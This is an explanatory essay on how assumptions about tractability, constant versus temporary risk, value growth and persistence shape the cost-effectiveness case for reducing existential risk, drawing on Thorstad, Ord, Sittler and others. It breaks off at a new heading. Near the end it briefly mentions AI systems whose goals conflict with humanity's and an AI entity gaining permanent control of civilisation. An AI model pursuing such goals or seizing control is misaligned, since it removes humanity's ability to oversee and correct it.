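# How tractability assumptions affect the cost-effectiveness case for catastrophic risk reduction

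## What goes into the cost-effectiveness of reducing a catastrophic risk?

Cost-effectiveness analysis estimates how much good a sum of money does in one use, so that funders can compare that use with others. Charity evaluators do this for malaria nets and vaccines. Philosophers and economists have tried to do it for efforts to prevent disasters that might kill most or all of humanity, such as controlling biological weapons or making nuclear war less likely. In these cases, the money buys a slightly smaller chance of an event that has never happened. Nobody can check the estimates against a record of past successes, so they depend heavily on assumptions.

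In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that a higher estimate of a risk to humanity's survival makes work against it more cost-effective. Most people would at first say that it does, since a probable threat usually deserves more effort than an improbable one. Breaking the calculation into its parts helps explain how this can be disputed.

### Events, probabilities and reductions

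Thorstad uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, in which intelligent life that began on Earth either dies out early or survives but permanently loses most of what it could have become. Most models cover only extinction, which is simpler to model because nothing of value comes after it. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but need not cause extinction. Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with a war that kills everyone. Counting only the dead, the second war is about 1% worse than the first. Parfit thought it was many times worse because it would also prevent all later generations from existing, whereas survivors of the first war could rebuild over some centuries.

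Published estimates of "the risk" often concern different events. Thorstad cites three for the period to 2100: Toby Ord's one in six for existential catastrophe, Martin Rees's 50% for the collapse of civilisation, and a median estimate of 19% for human extinction from participants at a 2008 Oxford conference. People could survive a collapse of civilisation, so the 50% and 19% estimates may be compatible. Existential catastrophe, as Ord uses the term, is also broader than extinction because it includes losses of humanity's potential that leave people alive.

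An estimate also needs to specify a time period. Per-century risk, written *r*, is the chance of an existential catastrophe in a century, given that humanity reaches the start of it. Cumulative risk is the chance of such a catastrophe over a longer period. Over *n* centuries of constant risk, it equals 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At 20% a century, the cumulative risk over five centuries is 67%, not the 100% that adding the risks would give. At 1% a century, it is just under 10% after ten centuries and about 63% after a hundred. The same formula converts yearly risk to per-century risk, so 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5% a century.

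A reduction in risk can be absolute or relative. A "10% reduction" in a 20% risk could mean that the risk falls to 10% or to 18%. An absolute reduction, *d*, is measured in probability, so a fall from 20% to 10% is an absolute reduction of 10 percentage points. A relative reduction, *f*, is measured as a share of the existing risk, *r*, so a fall from 20% to 18% is a relative reduction of 10%. The two are related by *d* = *f* × *r*. The same relative reduction is therefore a bigger absolute reduction when the existing risk is larger, which explains most of the intuition that large risks make better targets.

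### The product

Let *C* be the cost of a programme and *V* the value that survival secures, meaning the difference in value between a world where the catastrophe does not happen and a world where it does. Then:

good done per dollar = (*d* ÷ *C*) × *V* = *r* × (*f* ÷ *C*) × *V*

This is an expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A programme that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a thousand will almost certainly make no difference, but its expected value is still one thousandth of the value of humanity's survival. Some people reject this way of handling small probabilities, but the arguments that follow mostly rely on it, and Thorstad accepts it to argue with believers in existential risk reduction on their own terms.

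Tractability, which is how much a given extra effort lowers the risk, is *d* ÷ *C* in absolute terms or *f* ÷ *C* in relative terms. The choice of measure doesn't affect the result for a single risk at a single moment, but it can once somebody revises the estimate of *r*. Suppose a donor decides that a risk is twice as high as she had thought. The good done per dollar doubles if she holds relative tractability fixed, but stays the same if she holds absolute tractability fixed. She can't determine from the algebra which to hold fixed, and *V* may change too, since a more dangerous world may have a shorter future to protect.

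The cost in the formula should be the cost of the next bit of progress. Average returns are everything a field has achieved divided by everything it has spent, while marginal returns are what an additional dollar achieves. The two can differ widely even where the evidence is good. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs donations mainly to global health, expresses the cost-effectiveness of its grants as multiples of a fixed benchmark. In 2025 it generally considered only opportunities at 8 times the benchmark or better, and its average was about 16 times. A donor who used that average to value an additional dollar at the 8-times threshold would overestimate its value by a factor of about two. More funding also changes the marginal return. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, which announces new funding from the grantmaker Coefficient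 Giving, Reid (2026) acknowledges that the extra billions will lower the marginal cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's grants.

Estimating the marginal effect of funding also requires guessing what would have happened without the money. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* describes $276 million for 92 million malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and GiveWell thinks half of those nets would have reached people anyway. For an existential risk, the guess is about what governments, companies and other donors would do about the danger over decades, which is much harder to predict.

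### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Donors choosing between whole problems, rather than particular programmes, often split the calculation into importance, tractability and neglectedness. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, lists GiveWell and the careers charity 80,000 Hours among the organisations that have used this framework. It informally defines importance as how much better the world would be if somebody solved every problem in the area, tractability as how solvable the problems are, and neglectedness as how little the area gets at present.

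80,000 Hours also has a version with units, which Owen Cotton-Barratt developed in 2014. *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the framework, takes these definitions as its target (80,000 Hours calls the first two factors scale and solvability):

- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

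Multiplying the three factors cancels the intermediate units and gives the good done per extra dollar. For extinction risk, solving the whole problem means reducing the risk from *r* to zero, which is worth *r* × *V*. Tractability is the percentage fall in risk produced by a 1% rise in spending, which economists call an elasticity. Neglectedness depends only on current spending. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase if the world already spends $100 million on a problem, but a 0.01% increase if it spends $10 billion.

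Scoring the three factors separately causes problems because a tractability score can't be interpreted without knowing the level of spending it assumes. Suppose an extra $1 billion would remove a tenth of some risk. If the world already spends $10 billion on that risk, the new money is a 10% increase, and tractability is 1. If the world spends only $1 billion, the new money is a 100% increase, so tractability is 0.1 and neglectedness is ten times higher. The extra billion does the same amount of good in both cases.

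In practice, people judge tractability by intuition, which also picks up the other factors. A problem may look solvable because nobody has tried the easy things yet, so a scorer who adds marks for neglect counts the same fact twice. A problem may also be important because it is neglected: if governments are about to spend heavily on a danger, they will remove part of it without the donor, leaving less for her to remove than today's risk suggests. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. That seems a fair criticism of loose uses of the framework, which treat "neglected" as a recommendation in itself. In the version with units, neglectedness has no separate weight because it only converts dollars into percentage increases.

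The usual reason for splitting the estimate into factors, rather than estimating risk reduction per dollar directly, is that the factors are easier to check than their product. Hardly anyone has a trustworthy intuition about how much good $1,000 does against engineered pandemics, but people can look up roughly what the world spends on the problem and can at least argue about the size of the risk. The elasticity still has to be estimated, though, and for existential risks it is the factor with the least evidence behind it.

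### A billion dollars against extinction

In an invented example, humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction, concentrated in the next few years so that the people at risk are the 8 billion now alive. A $1 billion programme would cut the risk by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%. The absolute reduction is 0.1 percentage points, or one chance in a thousand. One thousandth of 8 billion is 8 million, so the programme saves 8 million expected lives at $125 each.

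Now suppose the risk is 0.01% and the billion dollars again buys a 10% relative reduction. The absolute reduction is one chance in 100,000, so the programme saves 80,000 expected lives at $12,500 each.

For comparison, GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, gives the average cost per life saved for the money GiveWell directed to four programmes in 2022–2024: $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives for childhood vaccination and $5,500 for malaria nets. The large Congolese grant is in the same range. GiveWell expects its nets to avert roughly 67,000 deaths, which works out to about $4,100 per death averted.

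At a 1% risk, the invented programme's cost per life saved is between a 44th and a 28th of that of GiveWell's top charities. At a 0.01% risk, it is two to four times theirs. The costs are equal at a risk of about 0.02% to 0.04%, or roughly one in 4,400 to one in 2,800. The low-risk version also compares poorly with GiveWell's recent funding. It would save an expected 80,000 lives, while GiveWell expects the programmes it funded in its 2025 reporting year to save 86,000. GiveWell directed $427 million in total that year, including some for work not mainly aimed at preventing deaths.

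These comparisons deserve some caution. GiveWell bases its estimates on studies of how nets, medicines and supplements affected the children who received them, whereas the one-tenth cut in the example is an assumption. GiveWell's programmes also mostly save very young children, while extinction would kill people of every age, who have fewer years left on average. Comparing years of life instead of lives would therefore favour GiveWell's programmes somewhat more.

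In the example, prevention is a hundred times better value when the risk is a hundred times higher, which seems to support the first answer most people give. This result depends on two assumptions that are easy to miss.

The example assumes that reducing the risk by a tenth costs $1 billion at both risk levels. Thorstad notes that cutting a risk from 20% to 10% may be harder than cutting one from 2% to 1%, although both halve the risk. If reducing the 0.01% risk by a tenth cost only $10 million, each life saved would cost $125, the same as at the higher risk, and the level of risk would not affect cost-effectiveness. The reduction could also cost more than $1 billion. A risk may be low because earlier spending has used up the cheap measures, and if the next tenth then cost $10 billion, each life saved would cost $125,000. The actual cost depends on the shape of the returns curve, which relates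 total spending on a risk to the risk that remains and cannot be worked out by arithmetic alone.

The example also counts only people alive now, so *V* is 8 billion lives whatever the risk. Parfit's comparison of the two wars suggests that this leaves out most of what extinction would destroy. Longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, would agree. If survival secured ten times as many lives, the two prices would fall to $12.50 and $1,250, and even the programme against the tiny risk would beat GiveWell's top charities. But the number of later lives depends on how long humanity lasts after this century, which depends on the risks it faces then. Thorstad shows that if those risks stay as high as the present one, the value of surviving this century is inversely proportional to the risk, and the hundredfold advantage of working on the larger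 risk disappears.

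## If risk stays constant, does a higher risk make reducing it more valuable?

The simplest way to value humanity's future is to multiply the value of survival, *A*, by the probability of avoiding extinction. If *R* is the total risk of extinction, the future is worth (1 − *R*) × *A*. Toby Ord calls this the trivial model. Because *A* is enormous, even a tiny cut in *R* is worth a great deal. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, objects that both numbers are poorly understood. A species that lasts a thousand centuries before dying out achieves something of value, though perhaps less than *A*. *R* is also the risk of extinction over all time, which people easily confuse with the risk this century.

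Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, proposed a different model, in which humanity faces a risk of extinction every century until it goes extinct. He found that the value of reducing the risk in this model is "large, but not overwhelming", and he used the model to identify the conditions under which it would be vast. Tom Adamczewski, writing as Thomas Sittler, explained the model from Ord's unpublished draft, and Thorstad later based *High risk, low reward* on it.

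### One gamble a century

The model rests on three simplifications. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. And extinction is the only catastrophe, so nothing of value comes after it. Humanity collects *v* for a century only by reaching the end of it, which has a probability of 1 − *r* for the first century, (1 − *r*)² for the second, and so on. Adding these up gives:

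value of the future = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

At a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth 4*v*, or four centuries like this one. At 0.2% it is worth 499*v*. The sum has infinitely many terms, but most of the value comes from the early centuries. At 1% a century, for example, the future is worth 99*v*, and half of that comes from the first 69 centuries.

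Now suppose somebody can lower the risk in this century only. The value of lowering it depends on what humanity gains by surviving the century. Humanity gains the century itself, worth *v*, and then begins the next one with the same prospects as before, worth *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*. The total is *v* ÷ *r*, which is 5*v* at a risk of 20% and 500*v* at a risk of 0.2%.

An absolute cut of *d* raises the chance of getting through by *d*. A relative cut of *f* raises it by *f* × *r*. So:

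gain from an absolute cut = *d* × *v* ÷ *r*

gain from a relative cut = *f* × *r* × *v* ÷ *r* = *f* × *v*

| Risk per century | Value of surviving this century | Gain from an absolute cut of 0.1 percentage points | Gain from a relative cut of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5*v* | 0.005*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.2% | 500*v* | 0.5*v* | 0.1*v* |

The higher risk makes risk reduction a hundred times less valuable if the reduction is a fixed absolute amount, but makes no difference if it is a fixed proportion of the risk.

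### Why the risk cancels out

A 10% relative cut in this century's risk removes two percentage points if the risk is 20%, but only 0.02 points if it is 0.2%. The first cut is therefore a hundred times more likely to save humanity. But humanity would then still face a 20% risk in every later century, so its expected future is a hundred times less valuable than at 0.2% risk. The two differences cancel, which makes the cuts equally valuable. In a passage that Sittler quotes, Ord writes that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes."

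If the risk were eliminated for this century only, humanity would have a safe century and then face the same prospects it faces today, a hundred years later. The gain is one extra century, worth *v*, whether the usual risk is 20% or 0.2%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of *v*. The value of an absolute cut, *d* × *v* ÷ *r*, can look enormous when *r* is tiny, but *d* can't exceed *r*, so no cut confined to this century can be worth more than *v*.

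Ord didn't think such gains were negligible. Halving this century's risk would add half a century of civilisation in expectation. He thought this gain was roughly proportionate to the difficulty of the task, since halving the risk might mean giving up new technologies or living under much heavier surveillance.

In the invented example of the $1 billion programme, a hundred times the risk made prevention a hundred times better value because the example counted only the people alive now. Ord's model also counts later centuries, and only a fraction *r* of the gain from a relative cut in risk falls within the present one. That is a fifth of the gain at a 20% risk and a five-hundredth at 0.2%. A given relative cut therefore benefits present people more when the risk is high, but the gain in later centuries is smaller by exactly the same amount, so the total is unchanged.

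The cancellation also depends on assuming that the risk is the same in this century as in every later one. Sittler uses separate symbols for the two in part of his exposition. If this century's risk is *r*₁ and the risk in every later century is *r*₂, the gain from a relative cut now is *f* × *v* × *r*₁ ÷ *r*₂. Raising *r*₁ alone makes the cut more valuable, as most people expect, while raising *r*₂ alone makes it less valuable. The value stays the same only if both rise by the same proportion. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a higher risk this century implies a higher risk in later ones. People who believe in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that humanity could leave behind, think it does not.

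The result also depends on holding the relative reduction in risk fixed. Ord preferred this assumption because he thought removing a percentage point of risk would be much harder when very few remained.

### The astronomical value thesis

Thorstad argues against what he calls the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best ways of reducing existential risk available today have astronomical value. He sets no numerical threshold for "astronomical", but he has very large values in mind. Another of his works, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites Nick Bostrom's argument that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth as much as saving a hundred million lives, even on conservative assumptions.

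Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives is very hard to reach if risk stays constant. If the population stays at 8 billion, a century contains 800 billion years of life, or about 11 billion lives of 70 years each. At a risk of 20% a century, Bostrom's tiny cut would be worth about 570 lives. At 0.2%, it would be worth about 57,000. For the cut to be worth a hundred million lives, the risk would have to be about one in a million per century, in this century and all later ones. Someone who puts the present risk at one in six can therefore accept Bostrom's figure only if they also expect the risk to fall or the value of a century to rise.

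*High risk, low reward* has a similar example, with a relative cut in risk of one part in a trillion. In Ord's model this is worth a trillionth of a century, and with 8 billion people alive that comes to less than ten months of one person's life. Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty might well be worth more.

A proponent of the thesis can reply that these calculations undervalue the future. Later centuries might be far better than this one, and an effective measure taken now might keep protecting people long after 2100. Thorstad examines both possibilities.

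### Letting value grow

Later centuries could contain more people, with longer and happier lives. If value grows linearly, with this century worth *v*, the next 2*v*, then 3*v* and so on, surviving this century is worth *v* ÷ *r*² instead of *v* ÷ *r*. Multiplying by the probability removed, *f* × *r*, gives a gain of *fv* ÷ *r*. If value grows quadratically, with centuries worth *v*, 4*v*, 9*v* and so on, the same steps give a gain of *fv*(2 − *r*) ÷ *r*².

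Growth makes every cut in risk more valuable, but it also makes that value depend on *r* again, and fall as *r* rises. With growth, most of the value lies in distant centuries, which humanity is unlikely to reach if the risk is high. A risk a hundred times higher makes a given relative cut a hundred times less valuable with linear growth, and about ten thousand times less valuable with quadratic growth.

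Thorstad also considers cubic growth, which might describe a civilisation settling space in every direction at a fixed speed, since its volume would grow with the cube of time. The table shows the gain from a 10% relative cut in risk. The three growth rows are Thorstad's, and the other two follow from his formulas.

| | *r* = 20% | *r* = 2% | *r* = 0.2% | *r* = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant value, cut in this century | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
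| Linear growth, cut in this century | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* | 500*v* |
| Quadratic growth, cut in this century | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* | 5 million *v* |
| Cubic growth, cut in this century | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* | 75 billion *v* |
| Constant value, cut in every century | 0.56*v* | 5.6*v* | 56*v* | 556*v* |

The values are astronomical only when the risk is low. Even with quadratic growth, if the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth adds less than five centuries' worth of value.

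The figure for cubic growth at a 20% risk, sixty centuries, is harder to dismiss. Thorstad doubts that such growth will happen. He points out that demographers expect the population to shrink, and that a civilisation would have to be remarkably determined to keep settling in all directions for many centuries. It would also have to start soon, because the table assumes that value starts growing immediately.

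When risk is high, the value of reducing it depends heavily on when the future becomes more valuable. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends Ord's model to cases where value rises quickly and then levels off at a ceiling. A cruder version is a single jump, after which each century is a thousand times more valuable. If the jump comes after ten centuries, a 10% relative cut in risk today is worth about 98*v* at a risk of 0.2% and about 11*v* at a risk of 20%. If it comes after fifty centuries, the cut is still worth about 90*v* at the lower risk but only 0.1*v* at the higher one, about the same as with no jump. Under constant risk, high risk and astronomical value are therefore in strong tension, but they don't contradict each other, since a large enough jump that came early enough would support the astronomical value thesis even at 20%.

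Exponential growth can remove the tension. Sittler notes that if population grows fast enough to offset the chance of extinction, each century contributes as much to the expected total as the one before, and the sum has no limit. At a risk of 50% a century, the population would have to double every century, and at 10% it would have to grow by about 11%. World population more than tripled over the last century, but neither Sittler nor Thorstad believes such growth could continue forever. Sittler thinks it is physically impossible, and Thorstad calculates that income per person, growing at 2.1% a year from $12,000, would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. He adds that vast wealth need not mean vast wellbeing, since a person a million times richer than someone else is hardly a million times better off.

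### Cuts that last

A measure taken today might also lower the risk in later centuries. For example, an international body that controls dangerous weapons could last several hundred years. But in Ord's model with constant value, removing the risk entirely for *N* centuries is worth only *N* times *v*, because the old risk returns once the protection ends.

Even a permanent cut can be worth surprisingly little. If a measure lowers the risk by a fraction *f* in every century for ever, the gain is:

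(*f* ÷ (1 − *f*)) × *v* ÷ *r*

At a risk of 20% a century, a permanent 10% relative cut lowers the risk to 18%. This raises the value of the whole future from 4*v* to about 4.56*v*, a gain of about 0.56*v*. A permanent 90% cut would lower the risk to 2% and gain 45*v*. The gain grows without limit as the relative cut *f* approaches 100%, though Thorstad knows of no proposal that would eliminate the risk permanently.

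Muñoz Morán argues that persistence, the length of time a cut in risk lasts, needs much more attention. His examples range from a law that the next government repeals after five years to a shield in space that protects the Earth from asteroids for thousands of years. But how much persistence matters depends on the level of risk. At a risk of 20%, a 10% relative cut lasting ten centuries is worth about 0.48*v*, most of the 0.56*v* that a permanent cut would be worth, because humanity has only about a one in seven chance of surviving those ten centuries. At 0.2%, the same relative cut is worth about 1*v* if it lasts ten centuries and 56*v* if it is permanent. Building institutions to last a very long time therefore makes most sense for people who think the risk is low.

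### Less than astronomical can still be cheap

Thorstad argues that high risk undercuts the claim that reducing risk has astronomical value, but he doesn't conclude that reducing risk is a poor use of money. He allows that the work may be quite valuable at present levels of spending, and he has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction.

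The $1 billion programme shows that reducing risk can be well worth the money even if its value isn't astronomical. If the programme cuts the risk by a tenth in relative terms, Ord's model values it at 0.1*v* whatever the risk. With a steady population of 8 billion, that is 80 billion years of life, or more than a billion lives of 70 years, at less than a dollar each. A relative cut of only one part in 50,000 would still cost about $4,400 a life, within the range of GiveWell's top charities. The size of the cut is an assumption, though, and a weak programme could easily fall short of one part in 50,000.

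The model does remove the argument from size. If the value at stake were astronomical, almost any chance of reducing the risk would be worth more than almost anything else, and nobody would need to look closely at how well a programme worked. The model caps that value at one century's worth, so the case for a programme depends on how effective it is. In a summary of *High risk, low reward* for general readers, Thorstad adds that both sides may have been helping their opponents. Campaigners who give alarming estimates of the risk weaken the case for astronomical value, and sceptics who call the alarm overblown strengthen it, unless one side or the other can explain why future risk will differ from present risk.

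Everyone should be unsure what the constant risk is, and this complicates the calculation. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites two economists who disagree about it. Nicholas Stern used a risk of 0.1% a year, and Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that was at least ten times too high. These rates come to about 9.5% and 1% a century, so surviving this century is worth 10.5*v* on Stern's figure and 100.5*v* on Ng's. Someone who finds the two equally credible should value survival at the average, 55.5*v*. Averaging the two risks first and then applying the formula would give only 19*v*. Most of the 55.5*v* comes from the possibility that the risk is low, so a pessimistic best guess reduces the value of a fixed absolute cut by less than the table suggests. This uncertainty doesn't affect the value of a relative cut confined to this century, which is worth *fv* on either figure.

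### Extinction risk and impatience

A constant extinction risk of *r* per century works like a discount rate, which economists usually use to give later benefits less weight. A benefit that arrives in ten centuries counts for (1 − *r*)¹⁰ of its full value, because there may be nobody left to receive it. Growiec and Prettner (2025) use this connection in *The Paradox of Doom* to argue that people who come to believe the risk of extinction is greater will have less incentive to prevent it.

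In Growiec and Prettner's model, humanity faces a risk *M* of extinction in each period. If humanity survives, each individual still faces a risk *m* of dying, which is the same at every age. They assume that people care less about the future only because of these two risks. An entirely selfish person therefore gives each period (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*) times the weight of the one before. Such a person doesn't care which risk kills them, because either death ends their consumption.

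Individual mortality and extinction risk have different effects once people care about their descendants. If births in a family exactly replace deaths, the weight per period rises to 1 − *M*, and the individual's own mortality no longer affects it. Having children is a kind of insurance against one's own death, because they can enjoy what a dead parent cannot, but it doesn't insure against extinction, because the children would die too. Growiec and Prettner get the same 1 − *M* in the long run for a planner who cares about a whole population of constant size. They also consider the perspective of a "selfish gene", for which a child is only a partial replacement because it carries half of each parent's genes. Individual deaths then cause some impatience, and extinction risk still counts in full.

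Suppose each person's yearly risk of death is 1% and the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1%. A selfish person would give a benefit a century away about 33% of its full weight, and the head of a steady family would give it about 90%. If both come to believe that the risk of extinction is 0.2%, the weights fall to about 30% and 82%, so both find investments with distant benefits less attractive. Growiec and Prettner infer that preventing extinction becomes less attractive too, which would put humanity in more danger and make people even more impatient.

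That last step is weaker than the rest. A higher extinction risk does make people discount a fixed future payoff more heavily, but the payoff from prevention isn't fixed, because a given relative cut removes more risk when the risk is higher. In a steady family with constant consumption, worth *u* in each period, the whole future is worth *u* ÷ *M*. Lowering the risk of extinction by a fraction *f* for one period is therefore worth *f* × *M* × *u* ÷ *M*, which equals *fu*, so *M* cancels just as *r* does in Ord's model. The incentive does fall as *M* rises for fixed absolute cuts, or for relative cuts that last. Growiec and Prettner don't separate these cases because they never model the decision to spend money on prevention.

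They allow one exception. If people believed that a particular measure would lower the risk, they could approve it and reduce their fears at the same time. But anyone considering paying for prevention presumably thinks it has some chance of working, so the exception may apply in many cases. The argument seems stronger for long-term investments in general, such as research that would produce benefits only after many decades.

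*The Paradox of Doom* is also theoretical and includes no data on whether people who fear extinction save or invest less. The current neglect of extinction risk isn't good evidence for the theory either. Growiec and Prettner observe that governments behave as if the risk were close to zero, and people who believe the risk is that low wouldn't be made impatient by it.

Even if the effect on incentives is real, people's incentive to prevent a catastrophe can differ from the value of preventing it. A selfish person who expects to die soon has little reason to pay for the safety of later generations, but those generations' lives are no less valuable. The incentives in the model also depend on people's beliefs about the risk, which may be wrong. If people overestimate a constant risk, they will undervalue the future they could protect. Incentives match moral value only for the planner, who counts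 everyone's welfare, and only if the planner estimates the risk correctly.

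## What changes if the danger is temporary?

Many people who think existential risk is high today don't expect it to stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations on many planets inventing technologies that could destroy them, then either learning to limit those technologies or dying out. He called the dangerous stage a time of perils. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses "time of perils hypothesis" for the view that the risk to humanity will stay high for some centuries, then drop to a low level if humanity survives. He thinks this hypothesis is the best way to reconcile a high present risk with the astronomical value thesis, but he doubts that the evidence supports it.

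### Two levels of risk

Thorstad changes Ord's constant-risk model by making the danger temporary. Humanity faces a risk *r* in each of *N* dangerous centuries, starting with this one. If it survives them all, the risk drops to a much lower level and stays there. Each century is still worth *v*. Let *S* be the value of the future after the danger ends. If the later risk is 0.1% a century, *S* is 999*v*.

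Someone now cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. Thorstad's formula for the gain is:

gain = *f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *S*

The first term is the value gained within the dangerous period, which is at most *f* × *v*. Thorstad calls the second term the crucial factor. It is the product of the reduction in this century's extinction probability, *f* × *r*, the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹, and the value of the safe future, *S*. Any very large gain has to come from this term.

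Thorstad calculates the gain from a 10% relative cut when the risk in the dangerous period is 20% a century:

| Later risk per century | *N* = 2 | *N* = 5 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 20 | *N* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

If the risk stayed at 20% per century forever, the same cut would be worth 0.1*v*. If the risk falls to 0.1% after two dangerous centuries, the cut is worth 16*v*, or 160 times as much. With fifty dangerous centuries, it is worth only about 0.1*v* again, because humanity would have about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving them all. Nearly all of that value comes from the dangerous centuries themselves.

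Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long, happy life will probably follow, she should try hard to survive it. If it lasts for a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

Even a short period of danger followed by low risk may not support the largest claims. With two dangerous centuries, a later risk of 0.01% per century and a steady population of 8 billion, Bostrom's cut of a millionth of a percentage point is worth about 900,000 lives, compared with his figure of a hundred million. Reaching his figure would require a later risk of about one in a million per century, but Ord puts the risk from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in 10,000 for the next century. Humanity would therefore have to reduce natural risks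 as well as those from its own inventions, or later centuries would have to be about a hundred times more valuable than this one.

### When a higher risk raises the value

If this is the only dangerous century, the value of cutting extinction risk by a given fraction is proportional to the risk. If the danger lasts longer, a higher risk affects that value in two opposite ways. The same cut removes more probability of extinction this century, but humanity is less likely to survive the dangerous centuries that follow.

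Thorstad's formula implies that the crucial factor is largest when the risk per century, *r*, is 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of centuries the danger lasts, though he doesn't work this out himself. The part of the crucial factor that depends on the risk is *r*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹. Its derivative is (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻² × (1 − *Nr*), which is positive when *r* is below 1/*N* and negative when *r* is above it. The crucial factor therefore peaks at a risk of 50% a century if the danger lasts two centuries, 20% if it lasts five, and 2% if it lasts fifty.

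The next table applies the full formula to a 10% relative cut, with a later risk of 0.1%.

| Risk per century during the danger | *N* = 2 | *N* = 5 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1*v* | 1*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.7*v* |
| 5% | 4.8*v* | 4.1*v* | 3.2*v* | 0.5*v* |
| 20% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 50% | 25*v* | 3.2*v* | 0.2*v* | 0.1*v* |

If someone puts the risk at one in six per century and then raises that estimate slightly, the change should affect how much she values a given percentage cut in risk. She should value the cut more than before if she expects the danger to last fewer than six centuries, and less if she expects it to last much longer. The value of reducing risk can therefore depend as much on how long the danger lasts as on how high the risk is.

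A fixed absolute cut in risk removes the same probability of catastrophe whether the risk is high or low. A higher risk makes the cut less valuable only because humanity is less likely to survive the dangerous centuries that follow. If only one dangerous century is left, the level of risk doesn't affect the cut's value.

Shortening the dangerous period would also help. Under the formula, ending it a century early is worth about as much as removing all of one century's risk, because either way humanity faces one fewer dangerous century. If the risk is 20% per century for five centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, the gain is about 82*v*, ten times the value of the 10% cut.

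### Why would the risk fall?

Pessimists usually think the risk is high because people have acquired technologies of unprecedented destructive power. Thorstad points out that future technologies will probably be far more powerful than today's, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. A pessimist who expects the risk to fall has to believe that people will learn to control the dangers faster than they create new ones.

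The time of perils hypothesis implies that somebody will cut the risk from 20% to 0.1% per century within a few centuries, and that it will stay that low in every later century. This is a belief about tractability, since it requires a relative cut of 99.5%. In the constant-risk model, a measure that achieved this today would be worth 995*v*, and few people would believe a charity that promised it. A donor may still be unable to do much now, because the people who succeed may be far richer or have tools that don't exist yet. But anyone who thinks the risk is barely tractable at any price has little reason to expect a safe future.

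Sagan attributed the danger to humanity gaining power faster than wisdom, and Ord agrees. Bostrom says an optimist could expect prejudice to recede and people to get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad finds these trends believable but much too weak to cut the risk a hundredfold or more. Ord makes a more ambitious argument, treating humanity as a single young agent that may acquire virtues such as patience and unity even if individuals don't improve.

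Thorstad tests two of these virtues, unity and patience. In a more united humanity, governments would value the whole world's safety instead of mainly their own nation's. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so unification would multiply the number of people such a country cares about by no more than twenty. However, a twentyfold rise in a government's concern could reduce risk by more or less than a factor of twenty, depending on how the risk responds to effort. As for patience, some governments have appointed commissioners or citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, but Thorstad expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

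Space settlement would offer good protection against natural disasters, since an asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But natural risks are a tiny part of what worries pessimists. Ord puts the risk from natural causes at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all causes. He puts the risk from climate change, where a second planet might also help, at one in a thousand. Most of the rest comes from engineered pandemics and from AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, and Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from either.

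Thorstad may slightly underrate the protection a Mars settlement would give. It would have to control its own air and would probably hear about an outbreak on Earth before a ship brought it. That would help against accidents and fast-moving plagues, but much less against an enemy that set out to kill everyone. Settlements around other stars would be safer, because a disaster that can't travel faster than light would take years to reach them. Thorstad accepts this, but such settlements are probably many millennia away, and a danger that lasts that long leaves the crucial factor close to zero.

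Thorstad deliberately leaves out the argument that advanced AI could end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of one entity able to manage every other risk. Humanity might also have to survive the danger from AI only once, because if the first system far more capable than people turns out to be safe, it will have a head start over any dangerous successor. But pessimists already count AI, the proposed escape, among the largest present risks. Permanent control by an entity with bad aims would itself be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if people fix an AI's values before anyone realises that rising consumption increases the risk, the AI may underestimate the danger and do too little about it.

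### Growing rich enough to be safe

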